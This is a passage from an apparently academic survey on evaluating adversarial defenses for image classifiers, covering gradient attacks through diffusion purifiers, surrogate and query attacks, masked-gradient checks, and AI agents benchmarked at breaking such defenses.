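The correction removed most of DiffHammer's advantage, and DiffHammer was clearly weaker against GDMP under majority voting. Under the any-error rule, the seven-point gap on DiffPure is 18 of 256 images, more than chance would usually produce, although Kassis and colleagues attribute small differences under this rule to chance. An attack that concentrates on vulnerable runs should do better when one error is enough and may do worse when it needs a majority. The results only partly fit this expectation, because DiffHammer had no advantage on GDMP under either rule.

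### What the expected gradient steers

The reply from Kassis and colleagues rests on a theorem about EOT. Let a path be the sequence of states from the noised image to the purified one, and let Q(x) be the probability that the classifier gives a wrong label at the end:

Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong label | purified image) · p(path | x) d(path)

The classifier's error probability for a given purified image doesn't depend on x. Assuming enough smoothness to differentiate inside the integral,

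∇Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong label | purified image) · ∇p(path | x) d(path)

The attack therefore works by making some paths more likely and others less likely. Writing the same average over the random draws gives

∇Q(x) = −E[ ∇M(x, ω) ]

where M(x, ω) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the right label in run ω. This is the EOT gradient, and the average of N runs approaches it as N grows.

According to the theorem, the attack optimizes the whole denoising process toward images that the classifier gets wrong. It changes only the states that the network receives as input, not the weights, although Kassis and colleagues describe this as modifying the purifier's parameters.

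They present the theorem as evidence that diffusion purifiers are vulnerable, but the derivation also holds for a perfect purifier. If the distribution of purified images were the same for every input within the attack budget, ∇Q would be zero and the attack would fail. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the gradient is large, that a practical number of runs can estimate it, or that following it leads to the best perturbation. In the example with two opposing groups, the expected gradient is zero even though an effective perturbation exists. The theorem is therefore compatible with the gradient dilemma, and the attack results are better evidence of whether the dilemma matters.

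### One error in ten or a majority

The scoring rule can change the verdict as much as the attack does. With ten purifications, the full-gradient attack left DiffPure at 17.19% under the any-error rule and 39.45% by majority vote. Kassis and colleagues also varied the number of purifications:

| Purifications per check | DiffPure, any error | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, any error | GDMP, majority |
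|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 8.59% | 8.59% |
| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 5.47% | 32.81% |

As with BPDA, some successes under the any-error rule are accidents, because with ten purifications per check, a 100-step attack can have 1,000 chances to hit a random error. Wang and colleagues found that even without an attack, only 76.56% of images were classified correctly in all ten DiffPure purifications.

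Accidents can't explain everything, though. Going from ten purifications to 128 barely changed DiffPure's score under the any-error rule, so nearly all the images that survived ten also survived 128. The score under majority voting improved with 128 purifications, even though the attack also used 128 runs per gradient.

Voting doesn't protect against every subtle change. Kassis and colleagues argue that it helps because noise dilutes large changes to single pixels, so they designed an attack that spreads smooth changes across neighboring pixels. The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 2.73% with one classifier and 3.13% with another, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. It limits a measure of visual similarity instead of the change to each pixel, so these results aren't comparable with those at 8/255.

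### Re-scoring saved images

Du and colleagues re-test the saved adversarial images to avoid counting chance errors as successful attacks. They purify each image many times with new noise and average the classifier's scores. Suppose every purification has a 2% chance of producing a wrong label and the attack has no effect. An attack that checks one purification at each of 100 steps and stops at the first error will appear to succeed on 87% of images. Purifying the saved images once more will give a wrong label for only 2% of them.

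To choose the number of replicates, the purifications they average for each image, they compared three trials on the same 60 CIFAR-10 images:

| Replicates per image | Robust accuracy in each trial | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.33%, 56.67%, 58.33% | 5.36 points |
| 30 | 55.00%, 58.33%, 60.00% | 2.55 points |
| 50 | 55.00%, 56.67%, 58.33% | 1.67 points |

They chose 50 purifications to balance stability against computing time. Three trials are too few to show that 50 is much better than 30, and repeating the trials doesn't reduce the error from testing only 60 images. The number needed also depends on the image. If 60% of purifications give the right label, a majority vote of 50 will be right about 90% of the time, but if only 51% do, it will be right about half the time.

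Re-scoring is much faster than repeating an attack. For the Langevin purifier, it took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for the full evaluation.

Du and colleagues also applied this procedure to saved images from DiffAttack, which adds losses at intermediate noise levels. The DiffAttack paper reported 46.88% robust accuracy for DiffPure. The saved images gave 55.49% with one new purification each and 61.57% with 50. This 6-point rise is due to scoring alone, because the images were the same. The 9-point gap between the reported figure and the single-purification result also reflects a different sample of test images, so lucky draws may explain only part of it.

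### Matching the rule to the deployment

The any-error rule is appropriate when an attacker can resubmit an image and needs only one success, as with a login system. The number of purifications should match the number of attempts the system allows. Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of robustness to M submissions requires at least M purifications per image. Kassis and colleagues note that spam and phishing filters may allow unlimited attempts, in which case even ten purifications are too few.

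If the defense purifies each image once and the attacker gets one attempt, the relevant score is the average accuracy over many fresh purifications of the final attacked image. Scoring by majority vote would be misleading, because an image misclassified after 40% of purifications would count as safe.

A majority score fits a defense that votes, and the evaluation should use the same number of purifications as the deployed system. Voting slows the defense. On the hardware Kassis and colleagues used, purifying a CIFAR-10 image took 5.3 seconds for one copy, 6.5 seconds for ten and 26.5 seconds for 128. If the defense averages scores instead, the evaluation should average them too. If an attacker can resubmit images, a borderline one may still succeed against either defense, so the any-error rule should apply to the repeated votes or averages.

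## Stand-in models and attacks without gradients

An attacker can avoid most of the computation a long loop requires by generating the adversarial image on a surrogate and testing only the finished image on the real defense. BPDA, by contrast, runs the real defense forwards at every attack step. Query attacks also run the real defense throughout, but they use only its outputs.

### The same defense with fewer steps

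A diffusion purifier can remove the same amount of noise in many short steps or a few long ones. Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure by computing gradients through a copy that covers the whole denoising range in fewer, longer steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. Stopping the loop early would save as much memory but leave noise in the image.

The derivative of such a copy can be close to the original's. For the equation dz/dt = −z over one unit of time, Euler's method gives a derivative of 0.366 with 100 steps, 0.358 with 20 and 0.316 with 4.

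Lee and Kim tested the finished images on the real defense, which takes 100 steps in the noisy version and 10 in the deterministic one:

| Defense | Steps in the attacker's copy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 20 | 46.84% |
| DiffPure | 10 | 50.12% |
| DiffPure | 4 | 62.93% |
| Deterministic DiffPure | 10 (full gradient) | 35.96% |
| Deterministic DiffPure | 4 | 36.41% |

Reducing the copy from 20 steps to 4 made the noisy version of the defense look 16 points more robust, but going from 10 steps to 4 made almost no difference for the deterministic version. Fresh noise may explain this, since a copy with few steps may approximate a noisy purifier poorly. In the *ADBM* results described earlier, a noisy purifier with five steps caused many clean images to be misclassified, while accuracy stayed high without fresh noise, even with a single step.

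The noise levels included in the copy also affect the attack. Lee and Kim proposed a defense that purifies the image repeatedly, at three increasing noise levels, and attacked it through six different copies. The three copies that included all the noise levels left robust accuracy at 56% to 57%, and the three that used only the highest level left it at 60% to 63%. One of the best copies took just seven denoising steps in total, so including every noise level mattered more than adding steps.

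Du and colleagues re-ran the shortened attack on DiffPure and measured 50.59% robust accuracy, compared with 41.76% for the full gradient. The shortened attack took about 4 minutes per image instead of 18. But the two accuracies may not be comparable, because clean accuracy was 87.06% in the shortened test and 93.33% in the full-gradient test, and clean accuracy can't depend on the attack. Du and colleagues attribute the lower clean accuracy to the shortened denoising, which suggests that they scored the images on the shortened copy of the defense instead of the full defense.

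Some attacks still compute gradients through a shortened copy of the defense. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* attacks GDMP through a copy that runs 6 denoising steps per round instead of the defense's 36. The paper justifies this by saying the full gradient is impossible to compute, but it can be computed with checkpointing.

### The hedge defense

Shortening also works for loops that optimize something at test time. The hedge defense (Wu and colleagues, 2021) takes 20 gradient steps on each image before classifying it. The steps raise the sum of the classifier's losses over all labels and may change each pixel by up to 8/255. The idea is that misclassified images have steeper losses, so the steps disturb wrong answers more than right ones.

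The original evaluation mostly used images computed on the classifier alone. Croce and colleagues instead computed them on a version of the defense with 5 inner steps, using BPDA for the backward pass and averaging over four random starts. They then scored the images on the full 20-step defense. These are the results for three adversarially trained classifiers at 8/255:

| Classifier | Without the defense | Defense, images from the classifier alone | Defense, images from the 5-step version |
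|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% |
| Middle | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% |
| Weakest | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.8% |

Attack images computed from the classifier alone make the defense look 3 to 9 points better than no defense. Images computed with the 5-step version remove nearly all of that gain, and the strongest classifier does slightly worse with the defense than without it. The attack therefore didn't need the full 20-step loop.

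### When a shorter copy gives a better gradient

For some loops, the shorter copy is also the stronger attack. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested a defense that compresses and decompresses a photograph 50 times with JPEG before classifying it. JPEG rounds numbers, so they used a smooth approximation of it to get gradients. On ImageNet at 8/255, the 50-round defense gave these results:

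| JPEG rounds in the attack | Accuracy of the 50-round defense |
|---|---|
| No attack | 69.92% |
| 50 | 67.92% |
| 25 | 65.74% |
| 10 | 58.76% |
| 5 | 43.56% |
| 1 | 7.10% |

A defense with only one round had 5.50% accuracy when attacked through that round, so the other 49 rounds added almost nothing. Räber and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness to gradient masking, another name for obfuscated gradients. One of their checks supports this explanation. Attack images computed through 25 rounds lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy only from 80.64% to 78.94%, and a useful gradient should have lowered it far more.

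JPEG probably changes an image much less after the first round, so one round approximates 50 well, but the smooth approximation of JPEG adds error to the gradient in every round. In DiffPure, every denoising step is necessary, so a stand-in with very few steps loses accuracy. An attacker therefore has to try stand-ins of several lengths and keep the lowest score on the real defense.

### The classifier without its loop

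The simplest surrogate is the classifier underneath the defense. A small error can spoil a transfer attack from this classifier, as shown by the re-test of SODEF, which lowered its robust accuracy from the published 57.76% to 52.2%. Croce and colleagues ran APGD on the classifier for 100 steps with each of three losses, and counted an image as broken if any of the three results fooled SODEF. Under a limit on Euclidean distance, robust accuracy was 58.2% for SODEF and 59.1% for the classifier.

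In the original transfer test, AutoAttack returned the clean image whenever it failed to fool the classifier, which happened on 53.9% of images. SODEF's score could therefore hardly fall below 53.9% unless SODEF mislabeled clean images. Any altered image that SODEF labeled correctly would raise the score.

Those altered images were also easy to correct, because AutoAttack stops raising the loss once the label is wrong. It therefore tends to leave images just past the decision boundary, where a small shift can restore the correct label. This made the test almost certain to show an improvement. Switching to APGD avoided both problems.

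The same error affected the purifier by Mao and colleagues, which appeared more robust to AutoAttack (67.79%) than to a plain margin-loss attack (63.83%). AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack, so this result should have prompted a check of the images.

Even a correct transfer attack can overestimate a defense's robustness, because its images aren't optimized against the purification loop. For AID-Purifier, the overestimate was 12 points on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the defense's accuracy was 62.0% on images made by attacking its classifier alone, and 29.1% when Croce and colleagues attacked the whole defense with BPDA. The classifier without purification scored 10.5%, so purification still seemed to help, but ordinary adversarial training can produce an SVHN classifier with over 40% robust accuracy.

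### One surrogate for many purifiers

An attacker may not need a copy of the particular loop. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, computed adversarial images through one diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tested them on eight other purifiers. They used 500 ImageNet-style photographs, a budget of 4/255, 40 attack steps and five random runs per gradient. The attack took 2.3 minutes per image. The table gives the share of images that the defended classifier mislabeled, for five of the eight purifiers:

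| Purifier | No attack | Images from the classifier alone | Images from the 3-step purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| Sample-specific noise injection | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% |
| JPEG | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |

Adversarial images computed on the classifier alone hardly affected DiffPure, so a transfer test using only these images would have made the defense look almost perfect. The 3-step surrogate had an average success rate of 80.4% across the eight purifiers and the undefended classifier, and 79.5% across the purifiers alone.

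In Wang and colleagues' experiment, every purifier protected the same ResNet-50 classifier, and the attacker had its weights. The results therefore support a narrower claim than their conclusion that breaking one defense can expose its whole family. They reply that a shared classifier isn't enough for transfer, because only 7.4% of the images fooled DiffPure when the surrogate was a simple mean filter. That result supports their reply, but it doesn't show that the attack would work without a shared classifier.

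Transfer was much weaker between adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures, where images from one fooled another 5.8% of the time on average. Images from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, even though they share an architecture. If a loop is built on an adversarially trained classifier, as SODEF is, the attacker should therefore start with that classifier's own weights.

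### Searching with scores

Query attacks treat the defense as a function that takes an image and returns an answer. A score-based attack sees the score of each class. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) gives the usual formulation, in which the attacker tries to minimize the margin

(score of the right label) − (highest score of any other label)

within a fixed number of queries. The attack succeeds when the margin becomes negative.

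Early methods estimated the gradient from small changes in the scores (*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, 2026), while later ones search directly for a better image. Estimating the gradient once for a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,073 queries if the attack changes one pixel value at a time. Square Attack instead changes a random square of pixels by as much as the budget allows and keeps the change if it improves the loss.

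The size of the change to the input matters for loops. In the two-basin loop with 200 steps, a gradient estimated from small changes is usually zero, but lowering the pixel's value by the full budget flips the label in one query.

### Searching with labels only

A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label and usually needs more queries than a score-based attack. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defense against score-based attacks, those attacks need dozens of queries, while decision-based attacks need thousands.

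Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, turned this into a search over directions. Each direction tells every pixel to move up or down, all by the same amount, and the attack looks for the one that reaches a wrong label with the smallest change:

1. Start with every pixel moving up, and no distance recorded.
2. Reverse a block of pixels. The first block is the whole image, followed by halves, quarters and so on.
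3. Query the defense once in the new direction at the shortest distance found so far. If the label is still right, discard the direction.
4. If the label is wrong, use binary search to find the shorter distance at which it changes, and keep the direction.

Step 3 saves most of the queries because the attack doesn't measure directions that are no better than the current one. The step assumes that the label stays wrong once it has changed along a direction. A loop with a jagged output can violate this assumption, and the attack may then miss a closer adversarial image. With enough queries, the search reaches a direction that no single pixel reversal can improve, but a better one may exist.

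Chen and Gu also propose RayS as a check on published defenses. In their tests, robust accuracy was up to 28 points lower under RayS than under PGD.

### The anti-adversary defense

The Anti-Adversaries layer is a clear case for this check. The layer changes the image in two gradient steps to make the classifier more confident in its predicted label. Its published robust accuracy was 79.2% at 8/255.

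Croce and colleagues point out that raising a classifier's confidence in its own answer doesn't change the answer. Apart from rare numerical effects, the defended classifier therefore gives every image the same label as the undefended one, including every adversarial image. But the confidence is high almost everywhere, which flattens the loss. This weakens PGD and score-based attacks such as Square Attack, which rely on changes in the scores.

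With 10,000 queries per image, RayS, which ignores the classifier's scores, left robust accuracy at 66.6% both with and without the defense. Adversarial images computed with APGD on the undefended classifier reduced accuracy to 63.7% in both cases, so the RayS result overestimated robust accuracy.

The designers had also run decision-based attacks, which left accuracy at 86.0% both with and without the defense, compared with 88.0% on clean images. The equal scores suggested that the defense did nothing. The attacks lowered accuracy by only two points, which suggested that they were too weak, perhaps because they ran for too few iterations.

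### Query costs for long loops

Every query runs the defense's whole loop. For the nine defenses that Croce and colleagues tested, classification took between 2 and 518 times as long as with the underlying classifier alone. With Anti-Adversaries it took 8 times as long, so 10,000 queries took about as long as 80,000 ordinary classifications. With the slowest defense, 10,000 queries would take as long as about 5.2 million ordinary classifications.

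At the 5.3 seconds per DiffPure purification mentioned earlier, 10,000 sequential queries would take about 15 hours per image, though an attacker can work on several images at once.

Randomness increases the number of queries an attack needs. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* lists defenses that add noise to the input or output for this purpose, and a purifier's own noise can have the same effect. RayS is especially sensitive to it. If one unlucky purification leads to a wrong label at a short distance from the original image, RayS records that distance and then rejects better directions that can't match it.

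The attacker can average scores or take a majority vote over several purifications, but 20 purifications per query would raise the total to 200,000 loop runs. A full-gradient attack with 100 steps and 20 runs per gradient needs 2,000 loop runs, which is equivalent to about 8,000 forward runs when recomputation and the backward pass are included.

A failed query attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, especially for a slow or random loop. DiffPure kept 85.42% accuracy under Square Attack, about twice its accuracy under an attack with full gradients. A successful query attack can still reveal a bad gradient, as it did for the equilibrium model that never converged. Comparing the defended classifier with the undefended one is often more informative than looking at the defended accuracy alone. If both have the same accuracy under the same attack, the loop has probably added no robustness.

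### A purifier that surrogates only partly broke

Räber and colleagues also tested learned compressors, most of which process the image only once. One of them, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting, and at high realism it fills in plausible texture where compression has removed detail.

With the high-realism version of the compressor, clean accuracy on ImageNet was 61.72%. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, attack images computed on the classifier alone reduced accuracy to 57.36%, and ten steps of PGD with the compressor's own gradient reduced it to 23.92%. Computing the images through a copy with less realism reduced it further, to 21.18%. The attack through this surrogate was stronger than the one using the exact gradient, which suggests that the exact gradient has some defects.

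More attack steps made a larger difference. These results are for 5,000 images, using the exact gradient:

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

At 4/255, the high-realism version's accuracy levels off near 19%, so many more steps of the same attack probably wouldn't break it. Part of its lead over the low-realism version comes from higher clean accuracy, 62% compared with 46%. But it also keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack, 31% compared with 17%.

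Räber and colleagues argue that realism itself, rather than gradient masking, makes the defense harder to attack. They point out that the attack succeeds almost completely at larger budgets and that the loss surface is about equally rugged at both settings. This is reasonable evidence that realism doesn't make the gradient worse, but the gradient could still be poor at both settings, because an attack with a poor gradient can succeed when the budget is large enough.

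The benefit also disappeared when the classifier was already robust. Adding CRDR to 11 adversarially trained classifiers lowered the robust accuracy of all of them, in one case from 43.98% to 36.20% at 8/255.

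## Telling a robust defense from a failed attack

Attacks on the compressor CRDR leveled off near 19% accuracy. From that figure alone, an evaluator couldn't have known whether the defense was partly robust or the gradient was partly wrong. Several checks can expose a wrong gradient, but a gradient that passes all of them may still be wrong.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if an attack works properly. They warn that the list may not cover every case of masked gradients.

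The first sign of a failed attack is that a one-step attack beats an iterative one. An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck. This sign appeared in the original tests of the purifier by Shi and colleagues. But if the gradient is exactly zero, both attacks fail equally and the sign doesn't appear.

A query-only attack should not beat a white-box attack either, because an attacker who has the weights can ignore them and send the same queries. A query-only attack did beat the white-box attack on the equilibrium model that never converged, which revealed that the gradient was bad. On DiffPure, the query-only Square Attack was even weaker than the flawed adjoint attack, so this comparison did not reveal the flaw.

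With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should reduce accuracy to zero, because the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. Defense-GAN's original tests failed this check. Passing it is only weak evidence that the attack is strong, since even a poor gradient can succeed when very large perturbations are allowed.

Random search should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. Random search is a very weak attack on images, so it also fails against many fragile classifiers. If the loss is linear and all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image affect it equally, moving each value up or down at random typically achieves 2% of the largest possible increase in the loss, and the best of 100,000 tries achieves about 8%.

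Finally, a larger perturbation budget should make an attack more successful, because it allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. However, an attack that improves steadily with the budget can still be much weaker than the best possible attack at every budget.

*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of quantum attention models, turns four such signs into pass-or-fail tests, and failing any of them rules out a claim of robustness. All 50 model runs passed. But each run tested only one example, and the budget test used the best loss found at each budget or any smaller one, which cannot decrease as the budget grows. In the separate PGD runs, the loss did not rise steadily in 5 of 40 cases.

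Treating a lack of warning signs as proof of a good gradient is also risky. *Fluently Lying* (2026) reports that white-box attacks strongly affected an object detector while images transferred from a surrogate model had almost no effect, and concludes that the gradients were informative. But the tests included no query attacks, and the weak transfer may only mean that the surrogate was a poor match for the detector.

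Software can screen for masked gradients before an expensive attack. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, reports that such a screen was right about 92% of the configurations it flagged, but this doesn't reveal how many masked gradients it missed. One of its tests, the first-order stationarity condition, measures how much more loss the attacker could gain from the current image x′, to first order:

ε · ‖∇L(x′)‖₁ − ∇L(x′) · (x′ − x)

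Here ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A large test result means that the attack hasn't finished. The result is zero when the attack has finished, but also when the gradient has vanished, so the test can miss the vanishing gradients that contracting loops cause.

### The study of nine test-time defenses

Croce and colleagues provide the broadest test of looping defenses. The leaderboard RobustBench excludes classifiers that optimize during inference, because its standard attacks may not be accurate for them. The study examined nine such defenses individually, and every published figure was too high:

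| Defense | Reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control (at 2/255) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Hedge defense | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-Adversaries | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Shi and colleagues | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Qian and colleagues | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
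| Mao and colleagues | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Yoon and colleagues | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Four defenses lost more than half of their reported robust accuracy. Another four, SODEF, the hedge defense, AID-Purifier and the purifier by Mao and colleagues, scored below the classifiers they were added to. Croce and colleagues conclude that these four weaken their classifiers. The evidence for this is good for AID-Purifier, which scored 5.5 points lower. The other gaps are two points or less on about 1,000 images, and the hedge defense lowered the score of only one of the three classifiers it protected. The re-test of Mao's purifier also used smaller batches than the original, which may have weakened it. A safer conclusion is that the other three defenses add no measurable robustness.

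Yoon's purifier did add robustness, but ordinary adversarial training adds more without the slowdown.

The best attack differed from one defense to the next, although each combined techniques that already existed. Croce and colleagues draw six recommendations from this:

1. Attack the underlying classifier and test the resulting images on the defense. Include perturbed images that failed to fool the classifier.
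2. Run score-based and label-only attacks on both the defense and the classifier alone, to check that the defense is actually more robust.
3. Attack the full defense with gradients where possible, using APGD with several losses and restarts.
4. If gradients fail, try several BPDA backward functions, including ones that use intermediate states.
5. Average over the defense's randomness, or remove it by fixing the seed.
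6. Design an attack for the particular defense, and check that it beats the general-purpose ones.

AID-Purifier and Mao's purifier had both been tested by their designers against adaptive attacks that did no better than simpler ones. Under the sixth recommendation, that result should have led to more work on the attack. Fixing the random seed can also show how much a defense depends on randomness. Doing so lowered the score of Mao's purifier only from 58.4% to 56.4%, so randomness contributed little.

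### Checks inside the loop

The warning signs show that an attack is failing but not where. To test the gradient itself, an evaluator can choose a direction v in pixel space and a small distance h, then compare two slopes:

v · ∇L(x) and [ L(x + hv) − L(x − hv) ] / 2h

An attack's gradient can be checked by comparing two estimates of how fast the loss changes as the image moves in a chosen direction. The first uses the computed gradient. The second, a finite difference, only runs the defense forwards, on two images a small distance h apart, and divides the change in loss by h. If the estimates disagree at a point where the loss is smooth, the program has omitted or miscalculated a derivative. If the defense is random, every run must use the same random numbers. Trying several values of h in 64-bit arithmetic helps, because curvature in the loss distorts the finite difference when h is large,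 and rounding errors distort it when h is very small.

In principle, a random direction will reveal almost any error, but the slope along it may be small. Errors are easier to detect along the direction PGD would take, v = sign(∇L).

A derivative can pass this test and still be useless over the distance an attack covers. Repeating the test with h equal to the attack's step size reveals the problem in a chaotic loop, but it can miss the cliff in the two-basin loop because a small step doesn't cross it.

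The evaluator can also log the length of the backward vector a(t) at each step. On a logarithmic plot, steady shrinking or growth appears as a straight line. The plot also shows whether the gradient was already tiny when it entered the loop or shrank inside it. If every step takes the image as input, logging the length of B(t)ᵀ · a(t+1) shows how much each step contributes to the pixel gradient.

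To check the gradient's direction, the evaluator can run the same backward pass in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and log the cosine similarity of the two gradients at each step. A sudden drop shows where rounding errors begin to dominate. This check can also fail, because a large, stable component that has no effect on the label can keep the similarity high even when a smaller component that affects the label is lost.

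If a loop is supposed to settle, the convergence residual shows whether it has, which is the main assumption behind the implicit gradient. The evaluator should measure the residual on attacked images as well as clean ones, because a perturbation can stop the loop from settling. Even when the residual is small, the implicit gradient may not give the strongest attack, as Yang and colleagues' results showed.

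Another check is to plot robust accuracy against the number of defense steps the attacker's gradient covers, scoring every image on the full defense. Accuracy should fall or level off as the gradient covers more steps. Against the 50-round JPEG defense, it rose, which showed that the gradient was bad. A flat curve is ambiguous because the attacks may be equally good or equally bad.

Finally, the evaluator can compute the gradient in two ways and compare the results, usually by cosine similarity. Wang and colleagues, who compared gradients across classifiers in their study of transfer between purifiers, point out that this measure treats every pixel as active, although robust classifiers effectively ignore many of them. A measure closer to what PGD does is

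∇L · sign(r) / ‖∇L‖₁

where ∇L is the more trusted gradient and r is the other one. The result is the share of the greatest first-order gain that PGD would achieve by following r. Two methods can still agree and both be wrong, for instance if both omit the same second derivatives.

### An invented evaluation

The classifier in this example and its results are invented. It labels a CIFAR-10 image after 20 passes through a recurrent network. Each pass takes the image as input and includes a gradient step that reduces the network's own prediction error. The loop is deterministic and is built on an adversarially trained classifier.

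The designers report 86% accuracy on clean images and 68% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, with cross-entropy loss and half-precision arithmetic. The evaluator starts with the warning signs, using 1,000 images for everything except the random search:

| Attack | Accuracy | Warning sign? |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 68% | – |
| One-step attack | 66% | Yes |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 60% | Yes |
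| PGD at 16/255 | 67% | Yes |
| PGD with no limit | 41% | Yes |
| 100,000 random perturbations, 50 images | 86% | No |

Four of the five signs appear. Adversarial images computed on the underlying classifier lower accuracy further, to 57%, so the published claim is already disproved. The evaluator still needs a good gradient to find out how far accuracy can fall.

**Finite differences.** On one image, the computed slope along PGD's direction is 0.84, but the finite difference gives 0.31. The software did not record the derivative taken inside each pass, so the computed gradient is missing all the second derivatives. After the evaluator restores them, the computed and finite-difference slopes along PGD's new direction are both 1.27. Over a full attack step of 2/255, the measured slope is 1.19, so the gradient is still a good approximation at that distance. PGD now leaves 62% accuracy. Square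 Attack still lowers accuracy further, which suggests another fault.

In the step-by-step log, the vector entering the loop has a median length of 4 × 10⁻⁷, and the pixel gradient is exactly zero for 310 images. Each pass through the loop multiplies the vector's length by 0.7. If each pass contributes in proportion to this length, the last ten passes supply 97% of the pixel gradient, so the loop's depth does little damage to the gradient. The main problem is the saturated cross-entropy loss. With a margin loss and 32-bit arithmetic, every image has a nonzero gradient, and PGD reduces accuracy to 51%.

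**Passes attacked.** The evaluator then varies how many of the last passes the gradient covers:

| Passes differentiated | Original attack | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 58% |
| 5 | 64% | 53% |
| 10 | 66% | 51% |
| 20 | 68% | 51% |

The original attack got worse as it covered more of the loop, but the corrected attack improves and levels off at ten passes, as predicted from the log.

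After 20 passes, the relative residual is 0.001 on clean images and 0.03 on attacked ones. Following the implicit gradient would achieve 98% of the full gradient's first-order gain on clean images and 90% on attacked ones. The evaluator keeps the full gradient because 20 passes fit easily in memory.

With the corrected attack, accuracy falls to 14% at a perturbation limit of 16/255 and to zero with no limit. The one-step attack is weaker than PGD. The final attack uses 100 steps of APGD with two losses and five restarts, and it leaves accuracy at 47%. Also counting the images that Square Attack or the transfer attack had already broken lowers this to 46%.

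The same procedure leaves the underlying classifier at 48% accuracy. The loop fails on 90 images that the classifier alone gets right and succeeds on 70 that the classifier alone gets wrong. If each of these 160 disagreements were equally likely to go either way, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 13 images. The gap of 20 images is therefore too small to show that the loop does harm, but the evaluation also shows no benefit.

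Tramèr and colleagues followed a similar order when they broke thirteen published defenses. They looked for a likely weakness in the paper and code, tried the simplest suitable attack, and added complexity only when it failed. Nearly all thirteen defenses had withstood attacks that the defenses' designers considered adaptive. In some cases, the loss was such a poor measure of success that even a perfect optimizer could have failed to change the label, a problem that checking the gradient's accuracy would not reveal.

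For a looping defense, the symptoms suggest these next attacks:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next attack |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes disagree at tiny distances | Missing derivatives or mismatched recomputation | PGD with the derivatives, states and noise restored |
| Gradient is tiny before it enters the loop | Saturated loss | PGD with a margin loss or rescaled scores |
| Gradient shrinks at every step | Contraction | Rescale the backward vector; then try BPDA or large-step queries |
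| Gradient grows, and slopes disagree over an attack step | Chaotic or jagged loop | Smoothed gradients or a search using loss values |
| Residual stays large | The loop hasn't settled | Backpropagate through the steps actually run |
| Gradient changes between runs | Randomness | Average more runs and test on fresh draws |
| Accuracy rises as the gradient covers more steps | Errors build up in the backward pass | Use a shorter copy and score on the full defense |
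| Slopes agree, but a query attack beats PGD | Plateaus or poor local maxima | More losses and restarts, or label-only queries |

### Evaluations by AI agents

AI agents can now do part of the work of adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 could not be automated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of published image defenses and asked them to produce adversarial images. Their strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the defenses in real research code and 87% of those rewritten as teaching exercises. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% and 79%.

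An earlier version of the study, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), shows where the agents got stuck. It counts a defense as broken when accuracy falls below half its clean value. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent on research code in that version, progressed through the 51 real implementations as follows:

| Stage | Implementations completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
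| Carry out a useful one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a successful iterative attack | 11 |

Many failures came from ordinary software problems. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of TensorFlow. The agents also never found the right fix when a defense had obfuscated gradients. One agent replaced a step that had no derivative with a backward function that returned the sum of the pixels.

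These results come from models released by mid-2025, so current agents can do at least this well. The highest possible score may be below 100%, because a defense that keeps more than half its accuracy under every attack can never count as broken.

In a later study of a related task, *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) asked agents to write four standard tests of small medical prediction models from written instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs, at total costs of $12 and $8 respectively. This shows that agents can reliably implement a specified evaluation, but they did not have to choose the attacks themselves.

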